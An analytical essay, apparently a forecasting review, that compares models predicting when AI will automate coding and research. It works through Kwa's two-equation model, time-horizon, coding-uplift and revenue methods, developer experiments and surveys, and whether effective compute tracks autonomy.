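The group had missed this delay for months, even though its model already had dozens of parameters, and it may have missed others. Kokotajlo had written in December that he wanted to think more about steps that must happen in sequence, because the model assumed that experiment compute would be the limit. Halstead adjusts crudely for such unknown delays by giving a 25% chance that something will stop AI from getting from the Automated Coder to the level of top human experts in less than six months.

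### Kwa's model in two equations

Kwa's version of Jones's equation puts automation directly into the labour term:

S′ = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

The second equation gives the share of research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E₅₀))

The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)), and E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, which is about 4.5 times as much at one end of Kwa's range for v and 67 times at the other.

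METR's note specifies eight inputs:

| Input | Value or range |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Total returns to labour and compute (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Difficulty exponent (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
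| Human research labour (L) | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute (C) | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa left out time horizons. In the AI Futures Model, the assumption about whether time horizons grow superexponentially can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and he didn't think anyone understood time horizons well enough to settle the question. He also left out research taste, partly because he sees early taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding.

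Several of his modelling choices make the forecast deliberately cautious. He assumes that AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it, and that one task can't substitute for another. His use of the Cobb-Douglas form for labour and compute makes the forecast less cautious.

The median date for 99% automation is 2032. In most simulations, software in 2035 is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient as at the start, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. So in this model, a company can have extremely capable AI in the mid-2030s without superhuman taste or complete automation.

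### Why the labour share hardly changes the date

Kwa tested how far each parameter moved the median date and found that β and the speed of automation mattered most. Even a β of 0.9 gave a date of about 2034, and slow automation pushed the date past 2036 only when going from 50% to 73% automation required more than a 37-fold gain. Labour's share of returns, which is central to the debate about a software intelligence explosion, made little difference.

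The reason is that labour and compute both grow enormously before 2032. Taking the middle of Kwa's range for f, going from 37.5% to 99% automation multiplies effective labour by about 60, and hiring multiplies it again by more than ten. In round numbers, effective labour grows 1,000-fold and compute 200-fold. With total returns of 0.9, the factor by which these inputs raise research output is:

| Labour's share of returns | Both inputs grow | Only labour grows |
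| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 140 | 2.1 |
| 0.35 | 196 | 8.8 |

Nearly tripling labour's share raises output by only 40% if labour and compute both grow, but fourfold if compute stays fixed. Forecasters who expect the supply of chips to keep growing fast can therefore agree on the date even if they disagree about how much labour matters.

A commenter's tests of METR's model support the same conclusion. The commenter replaced Cobb-Douglas with a CES function, so that a shortage of one input could hold back research. They had expected this change to be crucial, but it delayed 99% automation by only perhaps two years. They then switched off software progress entirely, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045 from compute growth alone.

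That result shows that the forecast depends heavily on the second equation. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the early 2026 growth rate of 13-fold a year, this would take 5.7 years, or until late 2031, without any help from AI beyond what it already provided. The full model's median is slightly later, so the extra research that automation makes possible roughly offsets the effects of ideas becoming harder to find and slower growth in chips. Most of the forecast comes from extending current growth along an assumed curve. Kwa agreed that the shape of the curve was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

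Kwa's parameters also rule out a software intelligence explosion. Near full automation, effective labour is proportional to (C·S)^v. With compute and human staff fixed, the growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(αv−β), so it rises only if αv exceeds β. The largest value of αv in his ranges is 0.23 and the smallest β is 0.3. The original note said this kind of acceleration was impossible without similar acceleration in the inputs. METR's revised version says, more accurately, that slower-than-exponential growth follows from leaving out taste and from "certain parameter choices".

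At the midpoints, αv in Kwa's model is about 0.07. The corresponding number in the AI Futures Model, m, is 0.248, so feedback from better taste in that model is more than three times as strong as feedback from automated labour in Kwa's. The taste feedback is the main thing Kwa's simplification removes.

### Guessed detail or missing mechanisms

Kwa objected that users of the larger model have to trust whoever chose its many parameters. He saw no empirical basis for assuming that an AI needs a time horizon of about 125 working years to automate all coding, or that each doubling of the horizon should be 10% faster than the last. He thought experiments and research taste would replace coding as a company's bottleneck at a far shorter horizon than 125 years. Kokotajlo agreed and used a lower figure.

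In the forum discussion of METR's note, Lifland replied that Kwa's model was "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040. He also doubted that measuring uplift would narrow the range of dates much, because there was so little evidence about current uplift or how it was changing.

Kwa thought that even rough guesses about uplift were evidence against the latest dates. If AI was as useful as having 1.6 times as many engineers at the start of 2026, his formula implies that it had automated 37.5% of the work. If the share had been at most 20% a year earlier, automation was rising steeply. At that rate, AI would reach 95% when its time horizon was 14 years, long before the horizon reached 125 years. Lifland then said that the 1.6 was out of date and should have been 1.8. This makes the rise about a third steeper, which supports Kwa's argument, but it also shows how uncertain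 the evidence was, since both uplift figures were the AI Futures Project's own estimates and nobody had measured the 20%.

Another commenter objected to treating a narrow range as an advantage, because people tend to trust precise models too much. Kwa answered that a forecaster shouldn't artificially widen a model's range to match a less certain overall view. He accepted that his own overall view was less certain than his model, which he had built and written up in about 15 hours. The larger model's results were also more certain than Halstead's overall view. In August 2026 it gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%.

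Kwa's approach seems better for predicting when AI will automate most research, because a reader can see which two or three guesses produce the date. It is of limited use for predicting what follows. Whether progress then accelerates depends on research taste, and leaving taste out of a model builds in an unstated assumption about it. In the AI Futures Model, that assumption is explicit and users can change it, although Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecasts of the transition to superintelligence less than its dates. He wrote in December that disputes about how to model this transition mattered more than evidence about particular parameters.

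The similar dates from the two models are weak evidence that either is right, because Kwa based his model on the December model and roughly copied its path for compute after 2030. With Lifland's parameters, the December model put the Automated Coder in late 2030, and he moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and shortages of data. Neither model treats data as a separate input. The December model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland expects that modelling it properly would make his dates a bit later, at least if AI-generated data is a poor substitute for real data.

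## Whether task length, coding speedup or revenue should set the date

Anyone who forecasts automated research has to use something observable today to estimate how much progress remains. The AI Futures Model originally used only METR's time horizon for this. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added coding uplift and company revenue.

### The case against time horizons, and for them

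The assumed shape of the horizon trend can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, as Kwa objected in his note for METR. The 2049 date assumes plain exponential growth. With Kokotajlo's other parameters, which include a lower required horizon, exponential growth gives 2035, so the range reflects disagreement about the required horizon as well as the shape of the trend.

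Even one forecaster's threshold can change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo cut his median for the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the doubling time he was using. Lifland and colleagues aren't sure that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

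The result also depends heavily on which tasks an evaluator picks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research considered software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He expected AI to have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. A company couldn't tell from these two numbers whether it could do without its engineers.

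Still, METR measures time horizons, and outsiders have reworked its data, whereas most figures for coding uplift are employees' guesses about how they would manage without AI. In April the AI Futures Project still considered the horizon trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. METR's new results led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

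### How each measure sets the compute requirement

In the AI Futures Model, task length, coding speedup and revenue are three ways to set the same number, the effective compute at which AI can do the full range of coding tasks. To set it with time horizons, a forecaster chooses how the horizon grows with effective compute and how long it has to be, then finds the effective compute at which the trend reaches that length.

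The forecasters use revenue in much the same way, fitting an exponential curve that relates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its ECI score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which is about a year of progress. They then guess how much revenue the company will have when it first gets an Automated Coder. Because the curve depends on ECI rather than the date, a slowdown in building data centres would delay the revenue too.

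Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as how many of its chips a company uses to serve customers and what margin it charges. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow soon, and their median estimates of the current rate are five- to sevenfold a year. At that pace, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by 14 to 17 months. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project tried a cruder extrapolation, in which the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion and reached $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The group gave this extrapolation some weight but said it was unclear what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

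The model already predicts coding uplift, so using uplift to set the date requires no extra curve. The prediction depends on today's uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the effective compute at which AI can do all of them. A forecaster who relies on horizons or revenue sets that compute requirement directly. One who relies on uplift enters how fast it is growing today, and the model calculates the requirement that fits. If uplift is growing fast, AI is moving quickly through the range of coding tasks and is probably closer to being able to do all of them.

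The three forecasters give coding speedup the most weight. They find it easier to guess how much an Automated Coder would speed up coding than to guess the task length or revenue that would correspond to one. They also expect the speedup's growth to stay closer to exponential, which makes the dispute about superexponential growth less important.

### A forecast from three numbers

Lifland and colleagues also describe a simpler version that needs no computer. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus one. If U₀ is coding uplift today, U is the uplift at the Automated Coder, and (uplift − 1) doubles every T months, the wait is

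T · log₂((U − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it arrives after 15 months, in November 2027.

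The table keeps the target at 20 and varies today's uplift across roughly the range that different kinds of evidence support.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | October 2028 | February 2028 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

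The target uplift affects the date less than today's uplift does. The full model's median uplift at the Automated Coder is 32, and using that instead of 20 adds only three and a half months.

The forecast also depends less on the shape of the trend, because it covers so few doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the wait falls from 21 months to 18. The same change halved the wait in the *AI 2027* forecast that used Lifland's threshold, which was more than 16 doublings away.

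It would fail, however, if uplift levelled off before reaching 20. Halstead suggests this could happen if agents also need good judgement and trustworthy behaviour, and these improve more slowly than technical skill.

A commenter on the update by Lifland and colleagues questioned whether any speedup of human coders is evidence that AI could replace them. If people do 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, coding goes 20 times as fast but still stops without the people. The three-number version treats a 20-fold speedup as enough. The full model separates speedup from replacement by requiring AI that can do every coding task, although it assumes that the automation curve eventually reaches that point.

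### Why the three methods agree

Task length, coding speedup and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder when Kokotajlo's parameters were used. He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the results.

Agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. One person chose all the parameters, presumably with the same general sense of how close the Automated Coder was. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. All three methods also use the same projection of effective compute, so an error in it would move every date in the same direction.

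Kokotajlo had one more check, which was to compare events with the *AI 2027* scenario. He judged that reality was moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and he brought his forecast forward by a month. The overall forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
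| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than his simple extrapolation, probably because the full model includes AI speeding up research and a doubling time that shortens near the end. The new methods haven't removed the long tail, since Lifland still gives a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

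### Experiments on developers

The best-controlled evidence on coding speedup comes from experiments in which METR randomly decided whether software developers could use AI on each task. The more recent experiment began in August 2025 and covered 57 experienced open-source developers and more than 800 tasks in their own projects (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had taken part in an earlier experiment finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). These are speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include no effect.

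METR believes both figures are too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users didn't take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may also have kept some away. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they did other things while an agent worked.

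It is unclear how much speedup these gaps could hide. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for missing tasks and developers, using values deliberately chosen to favour high speedups, and estimates a speedup of about 20%. But the data can't provide an estimate for developers who refused to take part, and they may be the most similar to an AI company's staff.

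In the earlier experiment, from February to June 2025, AI made developers 19% slower, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. This gap of roughly 40 percentage points is the main reason to distrust surveys. The slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026, because agents have improved so much since the experiment.

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as close to a lower bound on uplift at AI companies. That seems reasonable, since their staff have better models and more practice using them, although they work on different problems.

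### What technical workers report

Surveys give much higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median reported speedup was threefold. When METR asked in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

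METR expected the speedup to exceed the gain in value because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand, even though the project hardly needs one. The value figures are therefore a better guide to uplift, but people find them harder to estimate.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier mistakes, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

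On one question, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The first year's rise implies that (uplift − 1) doubled about every seven months. Their prediction for the second year implies a doubling time of about 20 months, far longer than Kokotajlo's. People often underestimate exponential growth, so this is weak evidence against his forecast, but the respondents weren't expecting the trend it depends on.

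METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tries to avoid self-reports by having a language model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The analysis covers only seven METR staff in one month and leaves out the tasks they did without AI, so it probably overstates the speedup as well.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

The highest estimates come from inside Anthropic. In late 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53, and they reported a 50% productivity gain, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

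Part of the problem is that "four times as productive" has several meanings. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt distinguishes between staff who work four times as fast at everything and staff who would need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI. The second claim is much weaker, because without AI they would not have chosen to do some of that work. In April he guessed that AI sped up work by a factor of about 1.55 across all activities and 1.75 for research engineering.

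If the fourfold figure were right in the stronger sense, Greenblatt would shorten his median forecast for the Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years. The simple formula's forecast changes by only about a year when uplift rises from 1.55 to 4. Greenblatt's forecast would change more because he would conclude that AI was much closer to full automation than he had thought.

The surveys matter even more for the doubling time. Lifland and colleagues compare the median uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an Anthropic survey with the fourfold figure seven months later. The gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

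Lifland and colleagues argue that overestimates don't affect this calculation much unless the bias has grown. That is true if staff always overstate the gain by the same percentage, but not if they add a fixed amount. The first survey showed a gain of only 25 percentage points, less than the 40-point error in METR's first experiment, so the true gain could have been close to zero and too small to calculate a doubling time from. The surveys also didn't cover comparable groups, since the first one selected heavy users of Claude Code. Starting from the 50% gain in Anthropic's larger survey would lengthen the corrected doubling time from 3.5 months to nearly five.

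METR also criticized one of Anthropic's smaller surveys, which the company had used in a February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### Estimating uplift from merged code

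In July 2026, Kwa tried to infer uplift from the output of Anthropic's staff. They merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2021–2024, and Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code merged in May to Claude.

Suppose that researchers used to spend a share c of their time on coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. If code output rises by a factor M, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a researcher uplift of

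U = M^c

With half their time on coding, this is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The result hardly changes in a CES function:

| ρ between coding and other work | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When ρ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less of their time coding as coding gets faster. They would write eight times as much code only after an extremely large coding speedup, which would also free a lot of time for other work. When ρ is high, they spend more of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup produces the same amount of code.

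Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, though. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, a case Kwa considers, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers who could use AI added about 1.8 times as many lines, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this lowers the range to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also generate code they would never have bothered to write by hand, some of them perhaps because it's fun.

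Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, partly because AI probably helps with other research work too. His METR colleague Nate Rush thinks the real increase in useful code could be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Kwa's formula converts that increase to an uplift of 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Rush's objection seems strong, since even moderate corrections for wordy and low-value code bring the estimate below 2.

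The August forecast extrapolates coding uplift, which Kwa's calculation doesn't determine even if he is right about researcher uplift. The same eightfold increase is consistent with a coding speedup of 5 or of 23, and 23 is already above Kokotajlo's threshold of 20. No company had an Automated Coder in July 2026, so if the true speedup was near 23, the threshold is too low for uplift measured this way. Coding uplift has a clearer endpoint than time horizons only if forecasters define it the same way for today's value and for the target.

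The evidence still counts against the latest dates. The formula gives early 2032 even with an uplift of only 1.2 in August 2026 and a doubling time of ten months, twice Kokotajlo's median. A date like 2049 would therefore require growth in uplift to slow drastically or stop, even if the surveys are inflated.

Choosing between 2027 and 2030 requires better measurements of the growth rate. In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated self-reported labour uplift and estimated that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in mid-2028, later than the 2027 date they favoured after METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR wants to repeat its survey with the same participants, which would show whether their uplift grows as they predicted. It also recommends that AI companies ask managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, since managers may judge this more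 accurately than the people doing the work.

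## Whether effective compute can stand in for the ability to work alone

The AI Futures Model converts a forecaster's estimate, whether it starts from task length, coding speedup or revenue, into the amount of effective compute that automated coding requires. This works only if an AI's effective compute determines how well it can work alone. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE rely on that assumption even more, because they have no variable for autonomy. In both, AI can do a task as soon as the largest training run passes the task's threshold.

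### What a compute threshold leaves out

In a threshold model, a six-month research project ranks higher than a one-hour bug fix on the same scale of difficulty, and AI becomes able to do it when a company trains with enough effective compute. That may be roughly right, but a long project also requires learning on the job and noticing when the plan has stopped making sense. If AI needs a different kind of training for that, putting more compute into the usual kind may not be enough.

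A threshold also doesn't specify a success rate, although agents sometimes fail at tasks they can do. The effective compute needed depends heavily on that rate. METR's time horizon of 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80% and, by extrapolation, eight minutes at 99%. If horizons double every 3.6 months while effective compute grows 13-fold a year, raising the success rate on the same tasks from 50% to 80% takes about six times as much effective compute, and raising it from 50% to 99% takes nearly 400 times as much.

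The models also treat two AIs with equal effective compute as equally capable. But one company might spend more of its budget on pretraining, the stage in which an AI learns to predict text, and another on reinforcement learning with long tasks. The second company's AI could be much better at working alone but no better at answering questions.

Autonomy can improve without further training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that AI performance on very large tasks depended more than he had thought on scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work. He expects fairly simple improvements in scaffolding to make AI significantly more useful.

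### Converting effective compute into ECI points and hours

In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues set the leading AI's ECI at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Since every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points in their model, Kwa's growth rate of 13-fold a year gives the rule

ECI = 161 + 13.5 · log₁₀(E/E₀)

where E is effective compute and E₀ is its level in August 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gets a similar slope by comparing AI models trained with different amounts of compute, which gives about 15 points for each tenfold increase.

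The table shows what one year's growth means for the other measures. It uses Kokotajlo's doubling times of four months for time horizons and five months for the gain in coding speed, and the past relationship between revenue and ECI. It leaves out any extra speedup from AI doing more of the research.

| Measure | August 2026 | One year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | 161 | 176 |
| Effective compute, relative to August 2026 | 1 | 13 |
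| Time horizon, relative to August 2026 | 1 | 8 |
| Coding uplift | 2 | 6.3 |
| Leading company's revenue, relative to August 2026 | 1 | 10 |

At Kwa's growth rates, larger training runs supply 5.6 of the year's 15 points and better software supplies the other 9.4.

### Horizons and compute have grown together

The best argument for using one number is that AI abilities tend to improve together. ECI would summarize its benchmarks poorly if models that did well on some did badly on the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also notes that ECI has been nearly linear in the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude.

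Time horizons show a similar pattern. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) finds that the time horizons of OpenAI's models and the company's spending on training and experiments both grew exponentially between 2018 and 2025, at nearly the same rate. This is weak evidence on its own, because many things in AI grew exponentially in those years.

They then ran a better test on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share almost the same training methods, so differences in ability should come mainly from compute. Ten times the training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after a correction for large models that had too little training data for their size.

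However, Whitfill and his coauthors measured horizons directly only for some of the Llama results, and less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the rest from scores on other benchmarks, which assumes that autonomy rises and falls with other abilities. The test therefore supports a link between compute and general ability more than one between compute and the ability to work alone.

### If compute growth slows

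If horizons depend on compute, they should grow more slowly when companies can no longer expand their computing so fast. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research progress depends on experiment compute and not on labour. After a while, software efficiency then grows in proportion to experiment compute, at ζ/β times its rate, where ζ is the returns to compute and β is the difficulty exponent. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, this gives

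growth of horizon = γ · (1 + ζ/β) · growth of compute

where γ, the slope from the test on open models, is about 0.45. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons. When they added human researchers to the equation and kept hiring at its usual pace, horizon growth fell by about 45% instead.

OpenAI's spending projections, reported in 2025, imply slower compute growth from about 2028. On that path, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than under simple extrapolation. The test on open models also showed some levelling off at the top. If that levelling off is real, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

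These dates are outdated because they assume that horizons double every seven months, and horizons have since grown about twice as fast. We can still apply the proportional rule to the newer trend. The table starts from METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026 and assumes that compute growth halves at the start of 2028, which raises the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2.

| Threshold | 50% horizon, no slowdown | 50% horizon, slowdown | 80% horizon, no slowdown | 80% horizon, slowdown |
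| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month | September 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| One working year | October 2028 | June 2029 | June 2029 | November 2030 |
| Three working years | March 2029 | June 2030 | December 2029 | November 2031 |

A slowdown matters most to forecasters who think automated research needs long horizons or high reliability, because more of the doublings they think are required would come after 2028. It would matter little if Lifland and colleagues are right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The proportional rule also ignores research done by AI, so it is too pessimistic if automated researchers can make progress without more chips.

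The August ECI rule implies a much smaller slowdown, at least at first. If software keeps improving fivefold a year, halving the growth of training compute lowers ECI growth only from 15 points a year to about 12. The two estimates differ because Whitfill and colleagues make software progress depend on compute.

### Software gains that depend on scale

Most estimates of software progress treat it as a multiplier that applies at any scale, so a new method that halves the compute needed for a small training run should also halve it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods.

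Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that pretraining had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times as efficient in total, and adding other known improvements kept the total gain below 100 times. Most of the remaining gain seemed to come from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target for prediction error, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

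Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the level that the compute trend for notable models had reached in 2023. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed another 3.7. Together, they made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The benefits of both changes grew with scale. In a training run of 10^16 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, the whole gain might have been only 20-fold.

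This makes the measured rate of software progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a company discovers nothing new but trains ever larger Transformers, all with one improvement that halves the compute needed at any scale. Compared with an LSTM, its software seems to improve by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with each larger run. The same software shows no improvement over time when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, because it is always twice as efficient.

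The 22,000-fold estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found little sign that new methods changed how performance scales. A version of its statistical model that allowed progress only through such changes predicted performance about as well as a version with no progress. But the newer published models it analyzed were usually also larger, which makes the effect of better methods hard to separate from the effect of scale. Controlled experiments are better suited to the question, although the ones behind the 352-fold figure used models with at most 29 million parameters, so that figure is a long extrapolation.

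If the finding holds, slower compute growth would also slow software progress. If 88% of software's 9.4 ECI points a year depends on growing scale, halving compute growth would lower total ECI growth from 15 points a year to about 8, close to what the proportional rule gives. The 88% estimate covers progress up to 2023, before companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so nobody knows whether it still applies.

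Scale-dependence matters even more for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which compute stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only until there is too little training compute to use them, after which capability stops rising. It also offers a more hopeful explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they expected more chips every year. If so, a company with a fixed supply of chips might look for and find different methods.

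### Gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Reinforcement learning can raise ability without a new pretraining run. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, mainly with reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. By the August rule, that gain equals over five months of progress, or a threefold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, also outscored the company's much larger GPT-4.5, which lacked reasoning training.

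Supporters of effective compute can reply that its definition already includes these gains as part of software efficiency. It matters more whether such training raises autonomy and general ability by different amounts, and on average it doesn't seem to have done so by much. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year after them. METR's doubling time for horizons fell from about seven months to 3.6 months. ECI therefore rose by about 3.5 points per doubling of the horizon in the earlier period and 4.2 in the later one. The periods don't match exactly, but the two measures sped up by similar amounts.

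The relationship between horizons and compute held up less well. With the slope of 0.45 from the Llama and Qwen models, 13-fold annual growth in effective compute makes horizons double about every seven months, as METR originally found. A doubling time of 3.6 months would require 160-fold annual growth. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss suggests that effective compute grew faster in 2026, but probably not by that much. More likely, companies now get about twice as much growth in horizons from each tenfold increase in effective compute, a change that a forecaster who had fixed the relationship in early 2025 would have missed.

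Individual models can also be far from the average relationship between ECI and time horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, ECI rose by about 7 points for each doubling of the horizon. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, it rose by about 3 points per doubling, after adjusting for METR's change of tasks. However, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the relationship may not have changed.

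Companies can also get better results by letting a model think for longer. OpenAI's Pro versions, for example, use more computation per answer. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than the standard GPT-5, but for GPT-5.5 the difference was 3 points. GPT-5.5 Instant, built for quick answers, scored 15 points below the standard GPT-5.5. If those two share a base model, as their names suggest, the longer thinking time raises the score by about as much as a year of progress.

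One of the AI Futures Model's developers doubts that longer thinking can replace a better model on hard tasks. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o's horizon levelled off at around ten minutes however much text it produced, while GPT-5's passed two hours. In the same discussion, the developer put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 10,000-fold in effective compute. The same gap is 24 points on the ECI, which the slopes above convert to between 40- and 60-fold. The August rule describes the current trend and may not fit the past, but the two estimates differ widely for a quantity that is supposed to measure capability.

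In August, Lifland and fellow forecasters wrote that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". They gave this as one reason for displaying ECI instead.

An index can still hide differences between skills, depending on which tests it includes. On Anthropic's own version of ECI, Claude Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months. An outside conversion to Epoch AI's scale put the model on trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guessed that Anthropic's version contained more coding and agentic tasks, so Mythos might be further ahead in autonomy than in general ability. A commenter pointed out that the conversion used Anthropic's own scores, so it couldn't show a difference between skills. Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, but that may be because Anthropic was catching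 up with its competitors.

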